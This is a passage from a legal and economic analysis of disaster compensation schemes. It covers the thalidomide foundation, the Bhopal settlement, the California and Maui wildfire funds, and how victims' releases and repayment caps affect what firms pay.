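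The government is now working on an injury table for COVID-19 products. HRSA denied Erica Samp's claim in 2024 for lack of evidence that a vaccine directly caused her illness. She sued in May 2026 to force Kennedy to publish a table, and the court has paused her case while his department writes the rules. A table would spare some claimants the hardest part of their case, proving that the product caused their injury, but they still could not appeal to a court if HRSA denied their claims.

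## Thalidomide, Bhopal and laws that took over the victims' claims

Families could refuse the September 11th fund and sue instead, and American vaccine claimants can still reject an award. West Germany and India gave victims no such choice. In 1971, the West German parliament extinguished the claims of people injured before birth by the drug thalidomide and gave them payments from a public foundation instead. India's government took over the claims of everyone hurt by the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal and settled them all in 1989 for $470 million. Each company paid a fixed sum, but the cost of the disaster kept rising for decades.

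### A German settlement becomes a law

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in October 1957 as a sedative and sleeping pill called Contergan. Many women who took it during pregnancy had children with severely malformed limbs and other injuries. The *Order of 21 November 2023* of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court puts the number of these children worldwide at about 10,000.

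Prosecutors charged Grünenthal's managers, and families joined the criminal case as parties. In April 1970, the company agreed with the families' lawyer to pay the children DM 100 million (about €51 million) if they and their parents waived all claims. Social insurers and welfare offices could still try to recover from the company what they had spent on the children (subrogation), so it reserved the right to suspend or reclaim its payments unless it was free of those claims too.

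Most families signed waivers, but the settlement was never carried out. The federal government instead proposed a public foundation, arguing that the children needed quick and effective help. Parliament passed the law in December 1971. It took effect in October 1972, on condition that Grünenthal paid its DM 100 million, plus interest, to the foundation. The government contributed another DM 100 million, half for thalidomide survivors and half for disabled people in general. The survivors' share came to DM 150 million, two-thirds of it from Grünenthal.

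Section 23 of the law extinguished any claims that survivors in Germany had against Grünenthal, its shareholders, managers and employees. These included the claims of families who had refused to sign in 1970 and claims that insurers and welfare offices had taken over. In the expression for a firm's expected payment, *a* was 1 for these survivors, because neither they nor the state could still sue.

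The legislators doubted that a German statute could end claims in other countries, so survivors living abroad received money only if they signed a waiver. Unlike survivors in Germany, they could decline the money and sue instead.

The foundation based its payments on the severity of the injury. It paid an initial lump sum of DM 1,000 to DM 25,000 and, except in minor cases, a monthly pension of DM 100 to DM 450. At those rates, the most severely injured would have received DM 160,000, or about €82,000, over 25 years.

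### Why the court upheld the law

In July 1976, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the families' claims under the 1970 settlement were property, which the German constitution protects. But it upheld the law because, in its view, the families had received claims of at least equal value in exchange.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht restated its reasons in its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010), an order refusing to hear new complaints from survivors. Grünenthal had limited its payment to DM 100 million, which would not have covered all the individual claims. The law increased the money available, set up an orderly way to distribute it and included the children whose families had not joined the settlement. It also let survivors keep their other social benefits in full. In return for taking over the claims, parliament had to ensure that the foundation's payments remained adequate.

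This reasoning is convincing for the families who had signed in 1970, since they had already agreed to exchange their claims for a share of a smaller sum. It is less convincing for those who had not signed. Some families were suing Grünenthal at the time of the settlement, according to a case record on Lexploria, a legal research site. The reasons restated in 2010 are based only on a comparison of the law with the settlement, not with what a successful lawsuit might have brought.

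The survivors whose complaints the court turned away in 2010 had estimated their losses at between €500,000 and more than €2 million each, relying partly on later law that might not have applied to them. Grünenthal's DM 100 million comes to far less, about €19,000 for each of the roughly 2,700 people who were receiving payments in 2013.

### Who paid for the higher pensions

Pensions did not rise in the first few years, although prices rose considerably. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über die Errichtung einer Stiftung*, a 1976 bill to correct this, proposed a single 30% increase at federal expense. Parliament added DM 50 million to the foundation that year and DM 170 million in 1980. Grünenthal's original money ran out in 1997, and taxpayers have paid for all the pensions since.

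The survivors' needs grew as they aged, because years of using their bodies in unnatural ways had caused further damage. Parliament doubled the pensions in 2008 and raised the maximum again in 2013, from €1,090 a month to €6,912. By 2024, about 2,500 people were receiving pensions of between €855 and €9,656 a month, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Auswirkungen des Fünften und Sechsten Änderungsgesetzes des Conterganstiftungsgesetzes* (2024). The report compares the general physical condition of survivors, who were then about 60, to that of people aged 80 to 85.

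Grünenthal voluntarily paid the foundation a further €50 million in 2009. Together with the DM 100 million, this brought its payments to about €101 million before interest. The 2013 pension increase alone cost the federal government €90 million a year, almost as much as the company had paid in four decades. Inflation explains only part of this difference.

The survivors did gain some legal protection when the source of their money changed. In its 2023 order, the Federal Constitutional Court held that their pensions count as constitutional property, even though taxpayers now fund them, because they replaced the survivors' claims against Grünenthal. The case concerned an Irish survivor with a German pension of €3,686 a month. The foundation had begun to deduct the €1,109 he received from the Irish state, and the court allowed the deduction despite the pension's constitutional protection.

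### India becomes the only plaintiff

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, escaped from a chemical plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide Corporation held 50.9% of the shares.

*The Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, 1985* (India Code) took effect the following February. Its stated purpose was to deal with claims "speedily, effectively, equitably and to the best advantage of the claimants". It gave the government the exclusive right to represent every victim, including the power to sue and to settle. According to a summary by InforMEA, an environmental law portal, India's Supreme Court later upheld the Act because most victims were poor and illiterate and could not have pursued their claims properly themselves.

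The Act replaced the many possible plaintiffs with a single one, which had far more resources but could also give up everyone's claims at once. The Act did not limit what Union Carbide owed.

Union Carbide also faced suits in federal court in New York. In June 1986, Judge John Keenan dismissed them under *forum non conveniens*, which allows a court to decline a case that belongs more naturally in another country. Much of the evidence and many of the witnesses were in India, and Union Carbide agreed to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts.

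India then sued in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In December 1987, the district court ordered Union Carbide to pay 3.5 billion rupees while the case continued. The state's High Court reduced this to 2.5 billion. Both sides appealed to the Supreme Court, which encouraged them to negotiate.

### The settlement of 1989

The parties settled in February 1989. Under the terms recounted in the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), Union Carbide would pay $470 million, about 7.5 billion rupees, by the end of March, and all civil and criminal proceedings would end. The company paid on time.

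The court made a broad estimate of the number of victims in each category and allocated money accordingly, without trying to calculate each victim's losses. People with permanent disabilities would receive between 50,000 and 200,000 rupees, and those with temporary ones between 25,000 and 100,000. The allocations for deaths come to about 230,000 rupees, or $15,000, for each person killed. The court also set aside money for medical treatment, minor injuries and lost property.

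In 1991, the court reviewed the settlement at the request of private parties. It left the $470 million in place but restored the criminal proceedings, ruling that the settlement should not have ended them. The settlement had no re-opener clause to let the parties revise the sum if the harm proved greater, but the court held that this did not make it invalid, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy Compensation*.

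Instead, the majority made the government responsible for any shortfall. They also told it to buy medical insurance for about 100,000 people who might fall ill within the next eight years, including children not yet born. The government never bought the insurance.

### What the victims received

The number of recognised victims eventually reached more than five times the estimate behind the settlement.

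| Category | Estimate in 1989 | Later official count |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Permanent disability and the most severe injuries | 32,000 | About 4,900 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,894 |
| Total | 105,000 | About 573,600 |

The figure of 4,900 is the total of 568,292 injured people in Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*, minus the temporary and minor injuries.

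The $470 million would have provided about $4,500 for each of the estimated victims. It came to about $820 for each person the government later recognised. India's original claim of $3.3 billion would have provided those people with about $5,750 each.

The fund grew before the government distributed it, because it earned interest and the dollar rose sharply against the rupee. The government eventually paid out about 30.6 billion rupees, an average of 53,000 per victim, in two rounds of almost equal size. The second round followed a court order in 2004. People who had only been in the affected area received about 50,000 rupees over both rounds, roughly $1,100 at the 2004 exchange rate. Awards for more serious injuries went up to 400,000 rupees.

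How badly the court underestimated the harm depends on which victims are counted. The numbers of deaths and temporary disabilities were each about 77% higher than the court had estimated. But minor injuries account for nearly all the growth in the total, and Union Carbide argued that their number rose because the government had chosen to compensate more people.

The low count of permanent disabilities is harder to interpret. It may mean that far fewer people suffered lasting harm than the court had feared, or that officials put many chronic illnesses into a less serious category. The Supreme Court of India said only that changes in categorisation might explain the difference.

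### The attempt to reopen the settlement

In 2010, the government asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more, arguing that the settlement had rested on wrong assumptions about the number of victims. It also sought money for environmental damage and for what the state had spent on relief and rehabilitation. By 2022, its claims totalled between 122 and 140 billion rupees, depending on how they were adjusted for the passage of time.

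The five judges unanimously rejected the petition in March 2023. They held that a settlement is valid unless fraud makes it void, and that no legal principle allowed a court to uphold it while increasing the amount. The government had not alleged fraud. It had also defended the settlement in 1991 and later opposed victims who tried to reopen it, even though it was supposed to represent them. The judges called the government's failure to buy the medical insurance "gross negligence" and told it to use the 500 million rupees left in the fund for any pending claims.

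Part of the court's reasoning about whether the money was enough is weak. The judges pointed out that the fund had produced a surplus and that claimants had received more than they could reasonably have been awarded. But a surplus shows only that the fund exceeded the awards the government had set, and the victims' losses could still have been much larger. The court did have some independent evidence, a 2009 calculation by an Indian official that victims had received nearly six times as much as people injured in road accidents. But that ratio may reflect low road accident awards in India as much as generous payments in Bhopal.

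Victims' groups condemned the ruling. The Open University's *Bhopal 2023* quotes Rashida Bee, who leads one of the groups, as saying that the judges had ignored arguments that Union Carbide obtained the settlement by fraud. But the judges had addressed an allegation of a fraudulent "midnight settlement" and rejected it because the court had held several hearings before approving the deal.

Thousands of survivors say that they, their children and their grandchildren still suffer from chronic illness caused by toxic waste left after the leak, according to *India*, a report by the German broadcaster DW. The government's claim for environmental damage failed along with the rest because, the judges reasoned, anyone could have foreseen such damage in 1989.

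### How an early settlement fixes the firm's cost

Suppose that 10,000 people are ill when a company settles, and another 40,000 fall ill over the next twenty years. Each loses $50,000. The company pays $500 million, which covers all the harm known at the time, but the total eventually reaches $2.5 billion. If the company pays nothing more, the fund can pay everyone $10,000, pay the first 10,000 people in full and the others nothing, or pay everyone in full with $2 billion from the state.

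Early counts tend to be too low when an injury takes years to appear, although a settlement could also overestimate the harm, at the company's expense. The Indian court relied on hospital records, which could not include people who had yet to fall ill. In Germany, the number of survivors was less of a problem than the cost of each injury, which nobody could judge while the survivors were still children.

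The two countries also divided the remainder differently. German survivors lived on modest pensions until taxpayers began to pay much more in 2008. India's government says it has spent 49.5 billion rupees on relief and rehabilitation, considerably more than the victims received from the settlement. According to Union Carbide's lawyers, the 1989 order also required the government to defend any future lawsuit against the company.

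A re-opener clause would keep the company liable for harm that appears later, but with one, Union Carbide would probably have offered less at the start or gone to trial. It told the court that it had accepted the settlement, without any finding that it was liable, only because the deal ended its exposure for good. A compromise would be to settle the claims of people already ill and leave out later illnesses, much as the first September 11th fund did. The company would have less certainty, but victims would keep claims that nobody could yet value.

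### Speed, jurisdiction and insolvency

The main argument for both settlements is that victims needed money quickly. The German foundation began paying in 1972, although the youngest survivors were already about ten years old. In India, Union Carbide paid within weeks of the settlement, but the victims waited much longer. In 2004, twenty years after the leak, about 15 billion rupees remained in the fund, twice the settlement's original rupee value.

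Victims can also be paid quickly without giving up the rest of their claims. American nuclear insurers can make emergency payments without requiring a waiver. In the Bhopal case, the Indian courts had already ordered Union Carbide to pay 2.5 billion rupees, a third of the eventual settlement, while the case continued. But the company was contesting that order, so victims might have waited years for this money too.

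Doubts about jurisdiction are a better defence of the Bhopal settlement. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, so India would have had to collect most of a large award through the American courts. Indian law imposed "absolute liability", a stricter rule than American strict liability, and Union Carbide could have argued that enforcing it violated its right to due process. If India had a 30% chance of eventually collecting half its claim, the claim's expected value was about $495 million, close to what India received. The sum was defensible given what people knew in 1989, but this does not justify making it final.

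Insolvency was less of a concern in Bhopal than the value of Union Carbide's Indian assets suggests. The company paid the $470 million, more than seven times that value, within about six weeks.

In Germany, civil claims would have depended heavily on whether Grünenthal had been careless. The journalist Valle Thiele writes that the first affected children were born in mid-1958 and that recognising the link with the drug took more than three years. Harald Stock, who later headed the company, apologised to survivors for approaching them so late but maintained that Grünenthal had developed the drug according to the scientific knowledge of the time.

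The courts' summaries of the German settlement do not show how much Grünenthal could have paid in 1970. If DM 100 million was its limit, that was a good reason to postpone any further payments rather than rule them out. The company survived and gave €50 million in 2009. Parliament could have made it contribute from future profits, as Japan later did with TEPCO.

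## Wildfire funds in California and Hawaii

California set up a wildfire fund in 2019 to pay for fires that its power companies might start. The shareholders and customers of the three largest companies finance it, and a company that acted imprudently before a fire must repay part of what it draws. Hawaii had no such fund in August 2023, when a fire destroyed most of the town of Lahaina on Maui and killed 102 people. The state, the county and several private defendants raised money for the bereaved afterwards, and in 2024 they agreed to settle nearly all the claims for about $4 billion.

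### Strict liability and PG&E's bankruptcy

California's constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes or damages their property for public use. Courts have extended this rule, known as inverse condemnation, to privately owned utilities. A utility whose equipment starts a fire is therefore strictly liable for the property damage, as the California Senate's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) explains.

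The usual justification is that everyone who benefits from a public service should share the cost of the damage it does. A city that runs its own power lines can spread that cost by raising its rates. A private utility first needs permission to raise rates from the California Public Utilities Commission, which refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge its customers for the cost of the 2007 fires.

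In November 2018, a decades-old Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) transmission line started the Camp fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later, partly because of claims from this and earlier fires. The fires' victims had to rely on a trust that received about half its funding in PG&E shares and has paid roughly 70% of the losses it approved.

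The California Legislature's *AB 1054* (2019), which the governor signed that July, created the fund to keep utilities solvent after another such fire.

### How a utility draws on the fund

California's wildfire fund can pay claims of up to $21 billion. Half the money comes from the utilities' shareholders and half from their customers, through a charge of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. The utilities may not add the shareholders' half to customers' bills. In May 2026, the fund had just over $14 billion. Like the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums, the fund makes companies share the cost of each other's accidents, but the utilities pay in before a fire.

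Victims sue the utility or settle with it rather than applying to this fund. Insurance that customers have paid for covers the first $1 billion, and the utility can then ask the fund for the rest. The California Earthquake Authority, which administers the fund, checks that each settlement was a reasonable business decision.

Insurers that have paid for burned houses can also claim against the utility through subrogation. The administrator normally approves settlements of these claims for up to 40% of the amount claimed, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 3292*, a copy of the current statute. Some insurers sell their claims to hedge funds at a discount instead of waiting, and the buyers try to settle for more than they paid.

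The Public Utilities Commission waits until the fund has paid before examining whether the utility acted prudently, a standard similar to negligence. Its finding determines how much the shareholders must pay back.

| Finding | What shareholders repay |
|---|---|
| The utility acted prudently | Nothing |
| It acted imprudently but had a valid safety certificate | The costs due to its imprudence, up to a cap |
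| It acted imprudently and had no valid certificate when the fire started | The costs due to its imprudence, without a cap |
| Its conduct showed conscious or wilful disregard of others' rights and safety | The costs due to its imprudence, without a cap |

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency, issues the certificates, which last twelve months. To get one, a utility must have an approved fire-prevention plan and carry out the recommendations of a review of its safety culture, among other requirements. The agency also reviews whether executives' pay depends enough on safety.

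A certificate also makes it easier for the utility to prove its prudence. The commission presumes that a utility with a certificate acted reasonably unless another party raises "serious doubt" about its conduct, which the utility must then dispel. A utility without a certificate has to prove its prudence from the start.

### Working out the repayment cap

The cap is 20% of the shareholders' stake in the utility's grid. Regulators start from the rate base, the value of the assets on which a utility may earn a profit. If B is the rate base for transmission and distribution and e is the share of it that shareholders finance, the cap is

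C = 0.20 × e × B

California Wildfire Fund's *Appendix 1* (2024) puts Southern California Edison's cap for 2023 at $3.873 billion, with e at 52%. This implies a rate base of about $37.2 billion:

0.20 × 0.52 × $37.24 billion = $3.873 billion.

The cap rises as the utility invests in its grid. By November 2026, it had reached $4.3 billion for Edison, $5.1 billion for PG&E and $1.5 billion for San Diego Gas & Electric.

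Suppose Edison has a certificate and draws $14 billion after a fire. Its shareholders must repay the share of the cost that the commission attributes to imprudence, up to a cap of $4.3 billion. They would repay $1.4 billion if that share were 10% and $4.2 billion if it were 30%. The cap applies above about 31%, so at 50% they would repay $4.3 billion instead of $7 billion.

Repayments for other fires within about three years count towards the same cap. If Edison had already repaid $3 billion, a second fire soon afterwards could cost its shareholders at most another $1.3 billion.

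While the fund has money, a utility gets back nearly everything it pays to victims above the insured amount. The expression for a firm's expected payment therefore reduces mostly to R, the expected recoupment. If Edison had an even chance of having to repay the full $4.3 billion, R would be $2.15 billion. Shareholders also owe regular contributions, whether or not there is a fire.

Nobody yet knows how strictly the commission will apply the test. By the end of 2024, it had not completed any reviews under the 2019 law, although utilities had reported losses from two large fires.

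### The Eaton fire

On January 7, 2025, a fire started near Edison's transmission lines above Altadena, a community near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings. The county fire department concluded in August 2026 that electrical arcing on an out-of-service tower had caused it. Edison had not used the tower's line since 1971 but had left it standing in case the company needed it again.

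Estimates of the damage go as high as $45 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire victims decry state law protecting utilities from cost of disasters* (2026). Edison's liabilities will probably be lower, because victims and insurers often settle for less than their losses. But even half the highest estimate would be more than the fund was meant to pay. The California Wildfire Fund (2025) warned that claims from this one fire might exhaust it, which would leave the other two utilities without the protection they had paid for.

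Southern California Edison (2026) reported that the fund owed it $645 million at the end of June. The company said it could not yet estimate its total losses and did not consider repayment to the fund probable. It maintains that it acted prudently. If the commission disagrees, Edison's shareholders would normally repay at most $4.3 billion, less than a tenth of the highest damage estimate.

### Edison's offer to the victims

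Nine months after the fire, Edison began offering compensation directly to owners, tenants and businesses. Submitting a claim does not affect anyone's rights, but a claimant who accepts an offer must release Edison from all liability. Edison has not admitted fault, and it is suing Los Angeles County and others for a share of the cost.

By October 30, 2026, Edison had received more than 5,550 claims and made more than 3,200 offers worth about $1.1 billion, according to T&D World's *Eaton Fire Claims Reach Yearly High as SCE Deadline Nears* (2026). Claimants had accepted nearly 80% of the offers, and Edison had paid over $625 million. It set November 30 as the last day for new claims.

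Lloyd Dixon and Jamie Morikawa of RAND reviewed the programme with data from Edison, which did not pay for the study. *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026) reports that Edison made an offer, on average, 36 days after a claim was substantially complete. After two earlier fires caused by Edison, agreeing on a mediation procedure alone took more than two years. About 60% of the claims came from people without a lawyer.

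But the programme had received claims for only a quarter of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building. The high acceptance rate therefore comes from the minority who chose to apply and does not show that most victims would find the offers adequate. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog and victims' lawyers warn that the offers may cover only 53% to 73% of the cost of rebuilding, according to KESQ's *SCE's wildfire recovery program offers $700 million to over 5,000 fire victims* (2026). The lawyers have a financial interest in persuading people to sue, but some of the people RAND interviewed also thought the offers were too low.

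The average calculated loss for a destroyed home was $1.95 million. Insurance covered about $1.1 million of it, and Edison paid just over $850,000. The homeowner's release does not end the insurer's claim against Edison. If the insurer settled for 40% of what it had paid, Edison, and eventually the fund, would pay another $440,000.

The release may save Edison's shareholders very little. If the commission found Edison so imprudent that it had to repay the full $4.3 billion, a cheaper settlement with one family would not reduce that amount. The saving would go to the fund and to the customers who finance half of it. The September 11 waivers similarly helped the airlines' insurers more than the airlines themselves.

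The release also leaves the fund's right to repayment intact. If evidence later showed that Edison had wilfully disregarded people's safety, the administrator could demand repayment from the company without a cap, but families who had accepted its offer could not claim more.

### A larger fund and a stalled bill

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 254, which would add an $18 billion account to the fund and extend the arrangement to 2045. Customers would provide half. Shareholders would pay $5.1 billion between 2029 and 2045 and up to $3.9 billion more if the administrator asked for it, according to T&D World's *California Lawmakers Pass Bill That Will Add $18B to Wildfire Reserves*. By the end of July 2026, the conditions that would require the utilities to contribute had not been met.

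The new account does not cover the Eaton fire. Edison's managers told investors on a conference call that it covers only fires that start after September 19, 2025 (transcript in Statementdog, *愛迪生國際 (EIX) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). If the original fund runs out, the law allows Edison to borrow against future customer charges for the Eaton fire, and customers would then pay for the shortfall over many years.

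Even the larger fund may be too small. In April 2026, the California Earthquake Authority estimated that a fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting twenty years (Risk & Insurance, *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund*, 2026). The Authority put forward changes that included abolishing strict liability for utility fires and ending insurers' subrogation claims.

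In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed limits on payments for pain and suffering and on lawyers' fees, which angered survivors. Legislators replaced his proposal with a smaller bill that lacked the protections the utilities wanted, and it failed when the Assembly declined to vote on it. The utilities now want a special session to make their repayment cap permanent, because it would currently end once the fund and the new account were empty. Customers would pay any costs of a future fire above the cap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026).

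The court has not yet decided whether Edison is strictly liable for the Eaton fire. Edison argues that a line it had not used for over fifty years no longer served the public, so inverse condemnation cannot apply. Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Judge Laura Seigle refused to rule in Edison's favour without a trial, noting that it had cited no authority for this argument. She had earlier refused a similar request from the insurers. The first trial is due to begin in late January 2027, and the district attorney is investigating whether to bring criminal charges.

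### Maui's fund and the $4 billion settlement

On the morning of August 8, 2023, a broken Hawaiian Electric power line started a fire in dry grass near Lahaina. Firefighters believed they had put it out, but it flared up again in the afternoon and high winds drove it through the town. Victims sued the utility, the state, Maui County, the landowner Kamehameha Schools and several other companies.

Three months later, Governor Josh Green announced the $175 million One Ohana fund. Hawaiian Electric contributed $75 million, the state $65 million and Kamehameha Schools $17.5 million, while Maui County and other defendants provided the rest. The fund offered $1.5 million for each death and smaller sums to people with severe injuries, in return for a waiver of claims against all the contributors.

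If the families of all 102 victims had accepted, the fund would have paid them $1.5 million each, or $153 million in total, and had $22 million left for the injured. Feinberg had recommended equal awards like these after running the September 11 fund. Some families chose to sue instead, and the fund did not settle the far larger claims for homes and businesses.

In August 2024, the defendants agreed to settle with individuals and businesses for $4.037 billion, including the $175 million in One Ohana.

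| Party | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Hawaiian Electric and its parent company | $1.99 billion (49%) |
| State of Hawaii | $870 million (22%) |
| Kamehameha Schools | $870 million (22%) |
| Maui County and the other defendants | $300 million (7%) |

Hawaiian Electric's parent company warned that month it might not be able to stay in business, because it had no state fund to reimburse its payments. It sold more than $500 million of new shares to pay the first of four annual instalments of about $479 million. State legislators approved Hawaii's remaining $807.5 million in 2025.

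Insurers had paid out more than $2 billion and wanted to recover it from the defendants. The defendants would agree to the $4.037 billion settlement only if it ended all the claims. In February 2025, Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that once policyholders settle, their insurers cannot sue the defendants separately and can seek repayment only from their own policyholders' settlements.

In California, the insurer's claim adds to what the utility owes. Hawaii's rule protects the firm from that extra cost, but the policyholder and the insurer must divide a fixed sum. If a family receives $600,000 from the settlement and its insurer recovers $100,000 of it, the family keeps $500,000 and the defendants still pay $600,000. The ruling kept the settlement from collapsing but did not end the dispute over how to divide the money.

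Payments took much longer than the announcement had suggested. Two years after the fire, most victims had received nothing from the main settlement. In late 2025, Hawaiian Electric expected to make its first payment in early 2026.

Victims had also accused the state of neglecting its own land and failing to prepare for fires, so taxpayers' contribution to the settlement was not simply a rescue of Hawaiian Electric. No court decided how much of the harm each defendant had caused. If the state paid more than its fault justified, the other defendants benefited. But without a settlement, Hawaiian Electric might have gone bankrupt, leaving victims to compete with its lenders for its remaining assets.

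### Do certificates and repayments keep utilities careful?

Joy Chen, who leads the Eaton Fire Survivors Network, calls the fire the predictable result of moral hazard. She and other critics point out that California's utilities have continued to start large fires since 2019. Four of the five top executives at Edison's parent company received higher bonuses for 2024, a year in which its equipment started many more fires. Mark Toney of the Utility Reform Network, which represents customers, wants a limit on what customers pay instead of a permanent limit on what shareholders pay.

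Pedro Pizarro, the parent company's chief executive, replies that the law keeps Edison "very accountable" and that repaying $4 billion would be very painful. Edison's dividends support his second claim. It paid its parent $860 million in ordinary dividends in the first half of 2026, so the $4.3 billion cap equals about two and a half years of dividends at that rate. The utilities also argue that investors need a predictable limit. Claims Journal's *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills* (2026) reports that Edison's customers could face hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs if its credit rating fell to junk.

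Even a large penalty can be too small to give a utility enough incentive to prevent fires. If removing an old line cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion fire from 1% to 0.5%, society would save an average of $100 million a year. If shareholders expected a 50% chance of having to repay $4.3 billion after a fire, they would save only about $11 million a year. If removing the line also guaranteed that the commission would find the utility prudent, they would save their entire expected repayment of $21.5 million a year, still far less than $100 million.

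This comparison leaves out who pays for the precaution. Between 2019 and 2024, regulators allowed the utilities to charge customers about $40 billion for wildfire prevention and liability. A utility may therefore take a precaution that its shareholders would not have paid for. But in the four years before the Eaton fire, Edison charged customers for hundreds of millions of dollars of transmission maintenance that it did not carry out.

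It is also unclear whether unlimited liability would work better. PG&E had no cap on its liability before the Camp fire, yet it still relied on a power line that was decades overdue for replacement. The fires since 2019 do not settle the question, because drought and wind also affect the number of large fires, and nobody can observe how the same utilities would have behaved without the fund.

The safety certificate is supposed to make up for the weaker financial threat. Edison received one in December 2024, less than a month before the Eaton fire, while the unused line was still standing. The certificate depends largely on whether a utility has approved plans and follows them, so a utility can qualify while a serious hazard remains. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety has found that some utilities do not give safety enough weight in executives' pay.

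A regulator may also hesitate to withhold the certificate over a backlog of repairs, because the utility would lose its cap at once, investors would demand higher returns, and customers would eventually pay more for electricity. A cap that rose with each serious safety failure would give the regulator a penalty it could use more readily.

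## What decides whether a fund protects the firm

California is unusual in asking for evidence of safety before it limits what a company must repay. The table compares its fund with the other schemes. The last column leaves out ordinary regulation, such as a reactor's licence.

| Scheme | Who finances it | Can victims choose? | Who is released | Can those who refuse sue? | Cap | Recoupment from firms | Exception for wilful misconduct | Safety conditions |
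|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11th fund | Federal taxpayers | Yes | Everyone except terrorists | Yes | Mostly the defendants' insurance | Right to sue, apparently unused | Only for taking part in the attacks | None |
| Price-Anderson Act | Reactor owners | Yes | Nobody in advance | Yes | About $16.3 billion per accident | Owners pay directly | None | None |
| Japan's nuclear scheme | TEPCO, other utilities, customers and the state | Yes | The reactors' suppliers | Yes, but not the suppliers | None | Yearly contributions | Not needed without a cap | None |
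| Swine flu programme | Federal taxpayers | No | Manufacturers and clinics | Only the government | None | Right to recover from negligent firms, hardly used | None for victims | None |
| Vaccine programme | Tax on each dose | Yes, after applying | Manufacturers and vaccinators | Yes, but not over design | None | The tax, whatever the injuries | Punitive damages, for instance for fraud | Proper manufacture and warnings |
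| Countermeasures programme | Federal taxpayers | No | Makers, distributors and providers | Only for wilful misconduct | Immunity instead | None | Yes, very narrow | None |
| Thalidomide foundation | Grünenthal, then taxpayers | Only abroad | Grünenthal, its owners and staff | Only abroad | Claims ended instead | DM 100 million | None | None |
| Bhopal settlement | Union Carbide, with the state liable for any shortfall | No | Union Carbide | No | $470 million | None beyond the settlement | None | None |
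| California wildfire fund | Utilities' shareholders and customers | Yes | The utility, if a victim settles | Yes | On repayments only | Repayment for imprudence | Yes, it removes the cap | Safety certificate |
| One Ohana fund, Maui | The state, the county and private defendants | Yes | All contributors | Yes | None | Firms paid in directly | None reported | None |

### Does accepting the money shield the firm?

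How much a release saves the firm depends on what would otherwise have happened to the victim's claim.

In four of the schemes, the firms had almost the same protection whether or not victims accepted payment, because the law had already ended or transferred the claims. The firms were the makers of the swine flu and COVID-19 vaccines, Grünenthal in Germany, and Union Carbide.

Where victims have a real choice between the fund and a lawsuit, a release helps the firm only if the claim would have cost the firm itself money. After September 11 the savings went mostly to insurers, and in California they may go mostly to the wildfire fund.

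A firm can lose a fund's protection if the government makes it repay what the fund paid out. But the government's right to sue for repayment has little effect if it is hardly used, as after September 11 and the swine flu programme. California's system is probably a stronger threat to firms, although still untested, because a regulator reviews the utility's conduct after a fire that draws on the fund.

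Exceptions for wilful misconduct cover fewer disasters than they seem to, because most industrial disasters result from carelessness or bad judgment about risk. Even a company that ignored a warning may not have intended any harm. An exception for gross negligence would cover more of these cases but would also make the firm's protection less certain.

A firm can also finance a fund itself. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP set up the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which Kenneth Feinberg ran. According to Heaton and colleagues, it paid more than $6.2 billion on over 220,000 claims, an average of about $28,000 per claim. Claimants could take interim payments and keep the right to sue, but they had to release their claims to receive a final payment.

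Suppose a claim has an even chance of winning $100,000 in court and would cost the firm $10,000 to defend. The firm can expect to lose $60,000. If it settles for $45,000, it saves $15,000. If a government fund pays the $45,000 instead and the victim's release ends the claim, the firm saves the whole $60,000. BP paid for its own releases, so they worked like ordinary settlements on a very large scale and protected it much less per claim than taxpayer-funded releases would have.

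### Why victims accept

The survey by Heaton and colleagues about a concert shooting shows how much the size of the payment matters. Each respondent read one of five versions of the story and said whether they would advise the victim to sue.

| Victim's economic loss | Payment from a fund | Would recommend suing |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | No fund | 85.2% |
| $55,000 | No fund | 89.7% |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | 51.5% |
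| $55,000 | $5,000 | 86.4% |
| $55,000 | $50,000 | 62.7% |

A $5,000 payment reduced support for suing by 34 percentage points when it covered the whole loss, but by only 3 points when it covered one-eleventh of it. Respondents also seemed to consider more than the uncompensated amount. Two groups read about a victim who was still $5,000 short, and support for suing was much lower in the group told that a fund had already paid $50,000.

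The payments did not change whom people wanted to sue. About 63% of those who favoured a lawsuit would have sued the security company, and that share was nearly the same with and without a fund. In every version, at least 60% of those who explained why they would sue mentioned accountability or retribution.

Unlike the people in this survey, the September 11 families had to give up their right to sue in return for the money. *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (Hadfield, 2008) examines how they made that decision, using a survey, interviews and emails. *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (Craig, 2008), an article from Hadfield's law school, reports that more than 150 injured people and relatives of victims took part. Only 10 of them were among the roughly 100 people who sued, which was too few to analyse statistically. Hadfield found some participants through others, so her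 sample may over-represent families who were in touch with one another and active in public debate.

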